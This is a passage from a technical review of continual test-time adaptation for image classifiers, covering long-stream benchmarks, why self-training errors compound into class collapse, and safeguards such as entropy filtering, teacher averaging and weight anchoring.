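Weakening the penalty raised EATA's accuracy on both joined ImageNet-C and CCC-Medium but lowered it on CCC-Hard. Lim and colleagues' results differ in the same directions, which suggests the penalty had less effect in their experiments.

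The results may differ because of how EATA decides which weights are important. Its official code measures importance on clean ImageNet images, but Press and colleagues used the first 2,000 images of the stream to avoid relying on source data. A model is usually more confident on clean images, which tends to make the gradients smaller. The importance scores would then be lower, and the same nominal penalty would restrain the weights less. This would explain the difference if Lim and colleagues followed the official code, but neither study tested this explanation.

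The choice of penalty also favoured EATA in the earlier study. A search on separate corruptions had selected a value of 100, but Press and colleagues kept 2,000 because it worked better on CCC itself. An operator would have needed labels from the stream to make that choice.

ETA has no penalty, so the penalty cannot explain its conflicting results. The two studies' results for ETA are within 0.2 points of each other on joined ImageNet-C but 18 points apart on CCC-Medium. Within the study by Lim and colleagues alone, ETA's accuracy on CCC-Medium ranged from 3.4% to 28.4% between runs. Small differences in the code or the images may therefore have little effect on a shorter stream but a large effect over 7.5 million images.

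### How test length affects the conclusion

A method can improve accuracy on joined ImageNet-C and still reduce it on CCC. Press and colleagues found that ETA more than doubled the unadapted model's accuracy of 18.0% on joined ImageNet-C and showed no sign of collapse over 750,000 images, but its accuracy fell to 1.1% on CCC-Medium. In experiments by Lim and colleagues, RoTTA reached 29.1% on joined ImageNet-C, 11 points above the unadapted model, but only 2.3% on CCC-Easy, almost 32 points below it. With ViT-B/16, EATA gained 4.3 points on joined ImageNet-C but lost 3.5 on CCC-Medium.

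CCC is longer than joined ImageNet-C, but it also blends corruptions and changes smoothly, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of length. Press and colleagues tested length more directly by running ETA on one corruption at a time. Its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. A test that stops near the peak therefore misses the decline.

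*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* found no collapse in a test of 256 batches (about 51,000 images) on CIFAR-10-C. A longer test might have given the same result, because Press and colleagues ran Tent on that benchmark for 100 million images without collapse. On CIFAR-100-C, however, Tent's error reached 90% within 150,000 images. Good performance on a long stream of easy images is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on a harder task.

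Average accuracy over a whole stream can also hide a collapse. Suppose a method classifies 40% of images correctly in the first half of a CCC-Medium run and none in the second half. Its average is 20%, still higher than the unadapted model's 17%.

### Returning to the same conditions

Repeating a set of conditions makes gradual damage to the model easier to detect. If the images are the same each time, any change in accuracy must come from the model or from how the images are batched.

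Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, proposed this kind of test and introduced PeTTA. Their example is a surveillance camera that records the same lighting changes every day. Their protocol repeats the whole sequence of conditions, with a few classes dominating each batch. They ran RoTTA through CIFAR-10-C 20 times, 3 million images in total. It did well for the first few passes, but its error then rose steadily until it exceeded the unadapted model's. RoTTA's original tests had covered only one pass.

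Lim and colleagues also used 20 visits, with a ResNet-50 and two sets of conditions. The first set has three kinds of noise and a change in contrast from ImageNet-C, with 5,000 images of each per visit and 400,000 in total. The second has clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches from 109 ImageNet classes.

| Method | Noise and contrast: visit 1 | Visit 5 | Visit 20 | Artistic styles: visit 1 | Visit 5 | Visit 20 |
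|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| ETA | 30.6% | 36.8% | 35.8% | 41.2% | 39.1% | 34.2% |
| EATA | 31.3% | 37.0% | 36.4% | 41.6% | 42.0% | 41.3% |
| RoTTA | 12.5% | 19.9% | 13.0% | 39.9% | 44.3% | 34.3% |
| CoTTA | 18.8% | 33.5% | 37.2% | 41.8% | 46.7% | 40.6% |
| PeTTA | 11.9% | 12.7% | 12.4% | 39.6% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| ROID | 35.3% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 46.0% | 46.2% | 46.2% |

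On the noise and contrast images, every adaptation method in the table was more accurate on the last visit than on the first. CoTTA's accuracy nearly doubled, even though it collapses on the two easier levels of CCC. Keeping earlier adaptations can therefore help when the same few conditions keep returning.

The results were less encouraging on the artistic styles. CoTTA had the highest accuracy in the table on visit 5, but by visit 20 it was 5.6 points behind ROID. RoTTA was still more accurate than the unadapted model at the end, but it was losing about 0.9 points per visit. At that rate, it would have fallen below the unadapted model after about two more visits.

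Lim and colleagues suggest that methods decline sooner on the artistic styles because these have only 109 classes instead of 1,000. The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, since Tent remained stable on CIFAR-10-C, which has only ten.

Lai and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10-C stream ten times, for 1.5 million images, and found no sign that accuracy suffered. CoTTA's average error over the ten rounds was 16.21%, compared with 16.2% for a single pass. The corresponding figures were 16.73% and 16.7% for RMT, 17.84% and 17.9% for EATA, and 14.15% and 14.1% for their own method, GOLD. The close match is surprising because accuracy changed considerably after the first pass in the other repeated-visit tests. Lai and colleagues report only the ten-round average, so their results do not show how accuracy changed from one round to the next.

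### From benchmark streams to real use

Whether 7.5 million images is a long deployment depends on how often the model adapts. A model adapting to video at 30 frames per second would process them in less than three days, while one adapting to a wildlife camera that takes one photograph per minute would need about 14 years.

CCC also leaves out much of what happens in real use. Its images are always corrupted, whereas many cameras mostly record ordinary scenes, where adaptation tends to reduce accuracy slightly. Its classes arrive in random order, every object belongs to a class the model already has, and the next batch arrives only after the model has finished adapting. CCC-Hard is a useful stress test, but a ResNet-50 with 12% accuracy would have little practical use, even though it beats the unadapted model.

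Conditions in CCC also change on a fixed schedule. Lim and colleagues made the timing irregular for one order of corruptions. ROID's accuracy with a ResNet-50 barely changed on CCC-Easy, from 50.0% to 49.5%, and rose from 9.6% to 16.5% on CCC-Hard. Irregular timing did not make the problem harder in this test, but one order is too few to generalize from.

Simulated driving comes closer to real use because conditions change as they might during a journey. Lai and colleagues used CarlaTTA, a set of driving-simulator sequences, and measured the overlap between predicted and true areas. On the sequence that moves from a city to a highway, the unadapted model scored 24.7, Tent 32.8 and CoTTA 33.8. When clear weather turned to rain, the unadapted model scored 71.8 and all four adaptation methods did slightly worse. Each score is an average over the sequence, so it does not show whether the gains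 were shrinking by the end.

Maharana et al. say continual adaptation is increasingly relevant to driving, medical imaging and robotics. But the long streams used by Press et al. and Lim et al. consist of benchmark images, not recordings from a deployed system. Alfarra et al. adapted a physical robot, but only for four minutes. None of these three studies reports a field trial lasting months, though one may exist elsewhere.

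## Why do self-training errors compound?

When a model trains on its own predictions, any bias in them enters the next update and can grow. Lim and colleagues give the usual account, in which errors accumulate over a long stream until the model assigns every input to one of a few classes. This account combines error accumulation with class concentration, and writers often add forgetting, but each of the three can occur without the other two.

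### Error accumulation, forgetting and class concentration

Errors can accumulate while the predicted class proportions stay the same. Suppose a classifier mistakes some leopards for jaguars and equally many jaguars for leopards, then trains on these mistakes. The confusion may spread to more images without changing how many are assigned to each class. In the extreme case, a model that swaps the labels of two equally common classes has zero accuracy but still predicts each class half the time.

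A method can have a high error rate without accumulating errors. When Hoang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10-C stream, ROID's error was 72.7% on both the first and twentieth visits, compared with 43.5% for the unadapted model. ROID adapted badly from the start but did not get worse, whereas RoTTA's error rose from 24.6% to 70.3%.

Forgetting can happen even when a model trains with correct labels, because a model fitted closely to foggy images may get worse at clear ones. Niu and colleagues measured forgetting separately by testing a ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet photographs after it had adapted to corrupted ones. When Tent ran without resets, accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell to 0% soon after the first three corruption types, so forgetting coincided with collapse. With EATA, clean accuracy stayed close to its original level. Accuracy on the current stream does not measure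 forgetting, and Kim and colleagues argue that forgetting should be a primary diagnostic for these methods.

Predictions can concentrate on a few classes before self-training begins. In the foggy ImageNet-C images that Nielen and colleagues studied, the source model classified a quarter as "geyser". Concentration can also develop when every prediction used for training is correct.

### A feedback loop with one shared bias

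In the earlier classifier of cats and dogs, d is the dog score minus the cat score, and the only trainable weight is a number b added to every d. If d is +1 for 60% of the inputs and −1 for the other 40%, the model labels the larger group "dog" and the smaller group "cat", each with a probability of 0.73.

Each input pushes b by g(d) = p(1 − p)d, where p is the probability of "dog". The average push is therefore

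0.6 g(1 + b) + 0.4 g(−1 + b)

At the start, every input contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.197, but the two groups' gradients point in opposite directions. The average gradient points in the larger group's direction, with magnitude 0.2 × 0.197, or about 0.039.

| b | d in the larger group | d in the smaller group | Average push on b | Share labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.039 | 60% |
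| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.087 | 60% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.126 | smaller group on the boundary |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.160 | 100% |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.074 | 100% |

By the time b has risen by 0.5, the push has more than doubled. The smaller group is now closer to the decision boundary, so each of its inputs pushes b down with a force of only 0.118, while each input in the larger group pushes it up with a force of 0.224. Once b passes 1, the smaller group also has a positive d, so every input gets the label "dog" and pushes b further up. The push fades only when the predicted probability of "dog" is close to 1 for every input. With a learning rate of 0.1, b takes a little over 80 steps to reach 0.5 and fewer than 50 more to reach 1.

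If the larger group is all dogs and the smaller one all cats, the model makes no mistakes until b passes 1, when its accuracy drops from 100% to 60%. If instead half the inputs are dogs and the larger group includes some misclassified cats, accuracy starts at 90% and drops to 50%. The updates are identical in both cases because they use no labels. The average entropy falls from 0.58 to 0.55 at b = 0.5 and to 0.35 at b = 2, so the loss keeps improving.

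The initial bias towards some classes can arise even when the stream is balanced. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) examined FixMatch, which learns from a few labelled images and many pseudo-labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, FixMatch's pseudo-labels were highly uneven even though the classes were equally common, which the paper attributes to similarities between classes. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (Ma, Li and Xiang, 2025) found the same kind of bias in ViT-B/16 after entropy minimisation on a class-balanced stream of noisy ImageNet-C images.

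*The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) also identifies the bias as a problem in a slightly richer model, a linear classifier that retrains on a new unlabelled batch at each step. When the classes are unbalanced, the bias and the other weights can get out of proportion. This does not happen with balanced classes, because the best bias is then zero. With two corrections, one of which fixes the bias, the classifier performed nearly as well as one trained with true labels.

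### When the loop does not start

Making the two groups equal in size stops the initial push, but the balance is unstable. If an unlucky batch moves b to 0.1, the average push becomes about +0.011, and b keeps rising.

If the initial predictions are more confident, b can stop rising before any label changes. Suppose the groups still make up 60% and 40% of the inputs but have d = +3 and d = −3, which give each group's predicted class a probability of 0.95. The average push starts at about 0.027, so b rises. As it does, the larger group's push weakens because its predictions become more certain, while the smaller group's opposing push strengthens because its inputs move towards the boundary. The two pushes cancel at b ≈ 0.36, which is too small a shift to change any input's label.

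An input pushes hardest when its distance from the boundary, d, is about 1.54. Moving an input closer to the boundary therefore weakens its resistance if d is below 1.54 and strengthens it if d is above. The table shows how large the majority must be for b to diverge when it starts at zero.

| Size of d in both groups | Probability of the top class | Majority needed for a runaway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | any share above 50% |
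| 2 | 0.88 | above about 59% |
| 3 | 0.95 | above about 86% |

Errors are therefore most likely to compound when predictions are both uncertain and skewed toward a few classes, as tends to happen under severe corruption. This may explain why Tent remained stable on CIFAR-10-C but collapsed on harder benchmarks, although *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* did not test whether confident predictions explained the difference.

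Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, found a similar threshold in label-free reinforcement learning for language models, where the model answers each problem several times and receives a reward for agreeing with its own majority answer. In Ding's mathematical version, each of N problems has two possible answers and its own weight, and all the problems share one additional weight. Suppose the model samples three answers per problem, and its initial confidence is equal across problems, with half favouring each answer. A small change in the shared weight then grows while the scores are below about 1.32 in absolute value and shrinks once they are above it.

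The outcome depends on whether the answers to individual problems become secure before the shared weight grows too large. Training on a problem makes the model more confident in its answer, and eventually that answer is no longer at risk. This takes longer as the number of problems, N, increases, because each problem receives only 1/N of the training. The shared weight receives a signal from all the problems at once, so its growth rate does not depend on N. With enough problems, the shared weight grows too large first, and the model gives the same answer to everything.

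Ding also tested the mechanism in a small transformer. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is more direct evidence for a shared-weight feedback loop than a correlation would be. However, the model trained on a fixed set of problems, whereas a deployed classifier usually sees each image once.

### The two phases of entropy minimisation

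The cats-and-dogs example has fixed features and one moving weight, but in a real network, Tent changes the features and keeps the final classifier fixed. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tracked these changes in *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) by running Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps, using ImageNet-C and two other collections of corrupted images.

They studied embeddings, the lists of features that the network computes for each image. To keep the analysis manageable, they restricted it to 16 broad classes, which cover about a fifth of the images. An algorithm called k-means sorted the embeddings into 16 clusters, and the researchers took two measurements:

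- The silhouette score is high when each embedding is close to others in its own cluster and far from those in neighbouring clusters.
- The shift distance is the average distance between the cluster centres and the mean embeddings of the classes in ordinary ImageNet photographs, after the best one-to-one matching.

Accuracy rose and then fell, with the turning point depending on the dataset. While accuracy was rising, the clusters became tighter and stayed close to the ordinary class means, sometimes moving closer. Changes in silhouette score and changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.70. Later, the clusters drifted away from the class means, and changes in shift distance and changes in accuracy had a correlation of −0.79.

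The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases over both phases. Accuracy can therefore fall without all the classes merging, even as the embeddings form increasingly distinct clusters. A likely reason is that the fixed classifier learned its boundaries from ordinary images, and those boundaries no longer suit the embeddings once they have moved. The correlations describe this drift but do not explain what starts it.

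A second experiment suggests that wrong predictions don't always produce bad updates. Press and colleagues split ImageNet-C images with moderate Gaussian noise into an adaptation set and a test set. They then removed from the adaptation set every image that the source model classified correctly, about 45% of the total. Adapting to the rest still raised test accuracy by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 when they removed nothing. Even when they removed every image whose true class was among the model's ten most likely answers, accuracy rose by 7.88 points.

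The updates therefore helped even though they came from images the model had initially misclassified. Some of those predictions may have become correct during adaptation, but the updates did not require most labels to be correct at the start. One explanation is that grouping similar images together improves the shared features even when the group is mislabeled. If so, the number of wrong labels is a poor predictor of whether errors compound, because that depends on how the updates change the features as a whole.

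The researchers also built a method for estimating accuracy without labels. It counts how many predictions change during adaptation, giving more weight to those that were initially confident. Its average error over 23 datasets was 5.75 percentage points.

### Bias that exists before adaptation

Nielen and colleagues place the cause earlier than the drift described in *The Entropy Enigma*. They argue that the distribution shift merges some classes, and so biases the predictions, before the first update. In the hospital where their model stopped reporting tumours, more than half of the tumour images were already in the "normal" region by then. Under moderate Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C, by contrast, the most common prediction after adaptation accounted for only 0.3% of the images.

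*SaTeen* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures the bias as the largest share of inputs that the model assigns to any one class. It proves, under certain assumptions, that if this share is large enough, entropy minimisation pushes the weights in a direction that raises the probability of that class. The theorem as stated gives no numerical threshold.

Their experiments also suggest that low initial accuracy alone does not cause collapse. They adapted a ResNet-50 with group normalisation to one ImageNet-C corruption at a time. In fog, the unadapted model was 33.6% accurate, and Tent reduced this to 3.7%. On pixelated images, accuracy started lower, at 28.4%, but Tent raised it to 48.2%. The kind of errors seems to matter more than their number, which fits the idea that fog makes the model predict the same class for many different objects.

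For vision-language models such as CLIP, Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, connect the bias to the geometry of the features. Corruption makes the features of different images more alike. If all of them lie close enough to one direction, the class whose text description best matches that direction comes first for every image. Kang and Guo then prove that the average probability of this class, p̄, satisfies

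p̄ ≥ exp(−H)

where H is the average entropy. The reason is that an image's entropy is a weighted average of −log p_c over the classes, and none of these values can be smaller than −log p for the top class. The top probability is therefore at least exp(−H) for each image, and averaging over the batch preserves the inequality. An average entropy of 0.69 guarantees the dominant class a probability of at least 50%, and an entropy of 0.1 guarantees at least 90%.

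The proof starts from a batch in which one class is already the top prediction for every image. It shows why entropy minimisation makes the model more confident in those predictions, but it does not explain how a class grows from a quarter of the predictions to nearly all of them. In their broader experiments, Kang and Guo observed collapse in nearly all of the seven vision-language models they tested.

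### Low entropy and large gradients

Shamsi and colleagues offer a different explanation, underspecification, in which many settings of the weights give equally low entropy but different decision boundaries. This would explain why their five runs of DeYO reached almost the same entropy but very different accuracies.

Each run's final weights were between 0.88 and 0.95 units from the source weights, and about 0.5 units from those of the other runs on average. The runs therefore moved in broadly similar directions, but the smaller differences between them were enough to change accuracy considerably. This explains why entropy cannot identify the best result, but not why errors would keep growing within a single run.

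In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) blame certain noisy images whose unusually large gradients cause large, disruptive updates to the model. They ran Tent with a group-normalised ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise. At severity 3, the gradients stayed stable in size and the model worked well. At severity 5, the gradients suddenly grew, then fell almost to zero as the model began to give every image the same label. Niu and colleagues built their method, SAR, to limit the effect of images that produce large gradients.

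The timing is consistent with this diagnosis but does not prove it. In the cats-and-dogs example, the push on b rises from 0.039 to 0.160 and then fades towards zero, even though no input is unusual. A surge in the gradients can therefore result from the feedback loop as well as cause it.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, SAR reached 28.4% accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with 5.4% for Tent, which suggests that controlling noisy updates matters for that corruption. In fog, SAR reached only 5.2%, so large gradients are probably not the main problem there. Errors may compound for different reasons under different shifts. Fog can create a strong bias before adaptation, while noise may create a weaker bias that harmful updates then enlarge.

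### Hoang and colleagues' model of collapse

Hoang and colleagues studied collapse mathematically in a two-class model where each input is a single number. Each class's inputs follow a bell curve, centred on μ₀ for class 0 and μ₁ for class 1. The classifier stores an estimated mean and variance for each class and assigns each input to the more likely class. After each batch, it moves each stored mean a fraction α of the way towards the average of the inputs it just assigned to that class.

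To imitate a difficult stream, the researchers deliberately changed some correct class 1 labels to class 0. Let ε_t be the share of the inputs labelled 0 that truly belong to class 1, p₀ the true share of class 0, and d_t the distance between the expected stored mean of class 0 and μ₁. They proved that

d_t − d_{t−1} ≤ α p₀ ( |μ₀ − μ₁| − d_{t−1} / (1 − ε_t) )

When the expression in brackets is negative, the stored mean of class 0 moves towards class 1. With μ₀ = 0 and μ₁ = 2, for example, d starts at 2, so any positive ε makes the expression negative. If ε stays at 0.1, the expression reaches zero at d = 1.8, when the stored mean has drifted from 0 to 0.2. A steady error rate therefore does not force a collapse. The model collapses completely only if ε keeps rising until it equals the true share of class 1, at which point the classifier labels everything as class 0.

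In a simulation with 6,000 inputs and equally common classes, Hoang and colleagues changed 10% of the correct class 1 labels at every step. The error rate ε rose gradually until the curve for class 0 covered all the data. When they left the labels unchanged, the classifier stayed accurate.

The theory also implies that classes with similar features are more likely to merge. When RoTTA was run on the repeated CIFAR-10-C stream, classes that were close together in the source model's features did tend to merge. RoTTA eventually labelled almost every animal "deer" and most vehicles "airplane".

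The proof assumes that the classifier starts out perfect and that the class proportions stay constant, and it takes the sequence of error rates ε as given. It shows that a rising ε leads to collapse, but the feedback loop that makes ε rise appears only in the simulation.

### How errors grow under gradual change

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analysed a stream whose inputs do change. At each stage, a linear classifier labels a new set of unlabelled inputs, and a new classifier trains on those labels. Their main bound rests on several assumptions:

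- There are two classes, and their proportions never change.
- At every stage, some linear classifier separates most of the data with a margin of 1/R, where R limits the size of the classifier's weights.
- Between stages, no input moves further than ρ, which is smaller than the margin.

Let L(θ, P) be the loss of the current classifier θ on the current data P, and θ′ the next classifier, trained on its own labels for the new data Q. With high probability,

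L(θ′, Q) ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) · L(θ, P) + α* + sampling error

Here α* is the loss of the best possible linear classifier on Q, and the sampling error shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows. The bound multiplies the old loss by at least 2 at every stage, and by 4 if inputs move by half the margin. Repeating this over T stages gives a bound that grows exponentially. With a factor of 4, unlimited data and a starting loss of 0.001, the bound is 0.256 after three stages and exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, after four.

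An upper bound can be too pessimistic, so Kumar and colleagues also constructed a sequence of datasets on which the loss does grow exponentially, at least doubling every two stages until it reaches 0.5, even with unlimited unlabelled data. However, if the classes are perfectly separable and the data unlimited, a classifier that starts with zero loss continues to have zero loss.

Adapting in small steps can still be much better than adapting all at once. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict gender from American school portraits taken between 1905 and 1935. Its accuracy was 98% on other portraits from those years and 75% on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised the 75% to 77%, while self-training through the intervening decades raised it to 84%. The gradual method also reached only 77% without regularisation, which limits the size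 of the weights. An unregularised classifier tends to change little during self-training because its predictions already match the labels it produced.

*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) later proved a bound in which the error grows only linearly with the number of stages. This bound must depend on different assumptions from Kumar and colleagues', since theirs allow exponential growth, and neither result shows that errors inevitably compound.

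Neither the model of Hoang and colleagues nor the bounds of Kumar and colleagues can predict when a particular ResNet-50 will collapse, because both leave out much of what happens in a deployed network. Both assume two classes in constant proportions, so they do not cover a camera that sees mostly cars for a minute and then mostly pedestrians. Neither includes a deep network whose features change as it adapts, or the recomputed batch statistics that Tent relies on. Kumar and colleagues also train their classifier fully at each stage, whereas Tent takes one small step per batch.

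The newer theory of Zhou and colleagues, which covers changing conditions and correlated inputs, shows that some error can remain however long the model adapts if the unsupervised loss is imperfectly aligned with the true one. Their measurements fit this emphasis on alignment, which was positive on the standard corruption benchmarks, where Tent improved accuracy, and negative when inputs were strongly correlated in time, where Tent collapsed. But their proofs assume that the adapted weights stay within a fixed distance of the source weights, which rules out runaway drift in the weights.

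## Can filtering, averaging and anchoring keep errors from building up?

Safeguards against error accumulation change which images the model trains on, its training target, how far its weights can move, or its loss. Some also use a second model that stays outside the self-training loop.

### Leaving out uncertain predictions

EATA selects the images that the model trains on. To find out which ones help, Niu and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to ImageNet-C photographs with Gaussian noise at severity 3. They sorted the images by the entropy of the model's predictions, trained on part of the list and measured accuracy on all of it. Low-entropy images helped more, and including those with very high entropy could reduce accuracy. EATA therefore multiplies each image's loss by

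S(x) = exp(E₀ − H(x)) if H(x) < E₀, and 0 otherwise

where H(x) is the entropy of the prediction. The usual threshold E₀ is 0.4 ln C for C classes, or 2.76 on ImageNet. Images below the threshold do not count equally. One with an entropy of 0.5 has a weight of 9.6, and one with an entropy of 2.5 has a weight of 1.3.

EATA also skips images whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier predictions. This saves computation, since similar predictions give similar gradients. It should also slow the concentration of predictions in a few classes. If most predictions were "geyser", the average would move towards "geyser" and EATA would skip more images predicted as "geyser". However, ETA, which relies on the two filters alone, still collapsed on the long streams of CCC-Medium.

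SAR filters by entropy for a different reason, which is to exclude images with very large gradients. Niu and colleagues could not use a single cut-off for gradient size because the normal size varies between networks and corruptions. They used entropy instead because it always lies between 0 and ln C, where C is the number of classes, and many images with large gradients also have high entropy.

Some images with large gradients have low entropy and pass the filter. To limit their effect, SAR looks for a flat region of the loss, where a bad update changes the loss only slightly. It computes the gradient g, moves the weights a small distance ρ in the direction that raises entropy most, and computes a new gradient at that point:

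g′ = ∇H(θ + ρ g/‖g‖)

SAR then applies g′ to the original weights. A flat region can still be a bad one, because a model that gives every image the same label with near certainty also has gradients close to zero. SAR therefore resets the model when average entropy becomes suspiciously low.

### Why confident errors pass

An entropy filter measures confidence, so it cannot exclude a confident mistake, and EATA gives such a mistake extra weight. In the earlier example of cats and dogs in thick fog, the filter delays the runaway but does not prevent it. The dogs had d = 5, three cats had d = 0.5 and one had d = 2.2, so the model labelled them all "dog". With two classes, the entropy threshold is 0.4 ln 2 = 0.28. At first, the filter excludes all four cats, but the dogs pass and slowly push the shared weight b upwards. Once b has risen by 0.25, the model is 92% certain that the cat with d = 2.2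 is a dog, so that cat also passes and adds to the push. The other three cats pass when b reaches about 1.95.

Chen and colleagues, who developed ZeroSiam, tested filters under worst-case conditions by adapting five networks, one image at a time, using only the ImageNet-C images that each source model had misclassified. They then measured accuracy on all the images. Average accuracy was 29.0% without adaptation, 21.7% with Tent, 33.5% with EATA and 33.8% with SAR. DeYO, whose filter also checks whether a prediction depends on the object's shape, reached 29.8%, compared with 44.0% when it could adapt to every image. The gains from EATA and SAR agree with the finding by Press and colleagues that wrong predictions can produce useful updates.

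A threshold can also become unsuitable when conditions change. In *Less is More*, Tan, Lyu and colleagues (2024) give each class its own confidence threshold, which starts at 1/C, where C is the number of classes, then rises as the model becomes more confident and falls when confidence drops. They report that fixed thresholds reinforced mistakes more. An adaptive threshold keeps more good predictions after a sudden change, but it still relies on the model's confidence, which also rises during a collapse.

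### Averaging the model and its predictions

CoTTA tries to produce better targets. It keeps two copies of the network, a student that trains by backpropagation and a teacher that follows it slowly:

θ′ ← βθ′ + (1 − β)θ

Here θ is the student's weights, θ′ is the teacher's, and β is usually 0.999. The teacher's predictions are both the student's targets and the system's output. Averaging over many steps smooths out the noise of individual updates, so the teacher is often more accurate than the student.

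When the source model has low confidence in an image, CoTTA also averages the teacher's predictions over 32 randomly altered copies of it. It skips this step for confident images because Wang and colleagues found that the alterations sometimes made those predictions worse. CoTTA then randomly restores some of the student's weights to their source values.

Wang and colleagues added these parts one at a time on CIFAR-10-C, with a WideResNet-28 and a single pass over 150,000 images. The table shows the error rates.

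| Method | Average | Brightness | JPEG, the last corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 43.5% | 9.3% | 30.3% |
| Tent | 20.7% | 12.2% | 24.9% |
| Averaged teacher | 18.3% | 9.4% | 19.9% |
| With altered copies | 17.4% | 9.4% | 18.7% |
| With random restoration | 16.2% | 7.5% | 17.3% |

The step from Tent to the averaged teacher does not isolate the teacher's effect, because CoTTA trains all the weights and Tent trains only γ and β. The last step, which adds restoration, is a cleaner test. On brightened images, which are close to ordinary ones, CoTTA did better than the unadapted model only with restoration. This suggests that returning weights to their source values preserved useful knowledge.

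Tian and Lyu (2024), in *Parameter-Selective Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, update only part of the teacher, aiming to protect its most important weights. Their method had an error of 14.8% on the same benchmark, compared with 16.3% for CoTTA. It is unclear why this works, because the formula in the paper does the opposite of the stated aim. They measure a weight's importance by its Fisher information, which is high when a small change in the weight strongly affects the predictions, but the formula protects the weights with low Fisher information.

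### The case against a moving teacher

In September 2026, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, argued that a slowly moving teacher only postpones error accumulation. After n updates, its weights are

θ′ₙ = βⁿθ₀ + (1 − β) Σᵢ βⁿ⁻ⁱθᵢ

where the sum covers all the student's past states. The share of the original source weights, βⁿ, shrinks towards zero. One pass through CIFAR-10-C in batches of 64 takes about 2,344 updates. With β = 0.999, the source share is then 10%, and after 20 passes almost nothing remains. With β = 0.9999, it is 79% after one pass, 1% after 20 and practically zero after 100. Random restoration puts some source weights back into the student, which the formula doesn't show.

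The researchers first removed restoration and CoTTA's other protections, leaving only the loss that trains the student to match the teacher. With a moving teacher, a ResNet-50 student was 27.3% accurate on one pass of ImageNet-C, 7.9% over 20 passes and 1.6% on CCC-Medium. When they froze the teacher at the source weights, accuracy rose to 28.8%, 31.3% and 27.2%. The unadapted model scored 18.0% on ImageNet-C and 16.8% on CCC-Medium.

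The gradient of the matching loss partly explains the difference. For class k it is p_k − q_k, where p is the student's probability and q the teacher's. If q stays fixed for an image, the gradient is zero once the student matches it. A moving teacher keeps shifting q towards the student's mistakes. A frozen teacher also makes mistakes, but they don't get worse. The student can still become more accurate than a frozen teacher, because the two networks process differently altered versions of each image and the student has to learn features that work for both.

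They propose freezing the teacher in existing methods and taking the final predictions from the student. The table shows accuracy with batches of 64. "×20" means 20 passes through the standard stream, and CCC-Medium is a single run of 7.5 million images. The model is a WideResNet-28 for CIFAR-10-C and a ResNet-50 for the others.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C ×20 | ImageNet-C ×20 | ImageNet-R ×20 | DomainNet-126 ×20 | CCC-Medium |
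|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 56.5% | 18.0% | 36.2% | 54.7% | 16.8% |
| Recomputed statistics | 79.1% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 54.4% | 27.3% |
| CoTTA | 56.0% | 52.8% | 50.5% | 45.6% | 8.3% |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 68.3% | 35.4% | 39.5% | 56.0% | 26.3% |
| RoTTA | 82.3% | 13.2% | 43.4% | 50.3% | 1.1% |
| RoTTA, frozen teacher | 79.7% | 32.9% | 39.7% | 56.6% | 21.7% |
| AdaContrast | 81.8% | 18.8% | 26.5% | 61.7% | 2.4% |
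| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 85.4% | 40.4% | 38.1% | 64.4% | 23.6% |

With a frozen teacher, every method in the table was more accurate than the unadapted model on all five streams, but much of that improvement comes from recomputing batch statistics. CoTTA's accuracy averages 45.1% and RoTTA's 46.1%, while recomputing the statistics without any training gives 46.4%. Only AdaContrast, at 50.4%, is clearly better. ViT-B/16 has no batch statistics to recompute, so its gains must come from training. On repeated ImageNet-C, methods with frozen teachers improved its accuracy by 0.9 to 3.7 points, with learning rates chosen using labels.

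Freezing the teacher also prevents some useful adaptation. It lowered CoTTA's accuracy by 17 points on repeated ImageNet-C, where the moving teacher had done very well. Even there, the moving teacher misclassified more and more images that the source model had classified correctly, which Sójka and colleagues take as a sign that it might eventually collapse. CoTTA with β = 0.9999 was ahead of the frozen-teacher version over 20 passes but fell below it in a test of 100 passes.

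A compromise is to update the teacher for one pass and then freeze it. This raised CoTTA's accuracy on repeated ImageNet-C from 35.4% to 45.0%, but lowered it on DomainNet-126 from 56.0% to 49.1%, below the unadapted model's accuracy. Freezing the teacher also doesn't protect against a badly chosen learning rate. At ten times the usual rate, RoTTA with a frozen teacher was only 4.1% accurate on repeated ImageNet-C.

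### Keeping the weights near the source

EATA's main protection on long streams is a penalty on changes to important weights:

λ Σᵢ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ⁰ is the source value of a weight, λ sets the strength of the penalty and ωᵢ is the weight's importance, measured by its Fisher information. The Fisher information is the average squared gradient on a small set of ordinary images, with the model's own predictions as labels. A larger ωᵢ keeps the weight closer to its source value. EATA, which stayed well above the unadapted model on CCC-Medium, differs from ETA in having this penalty.

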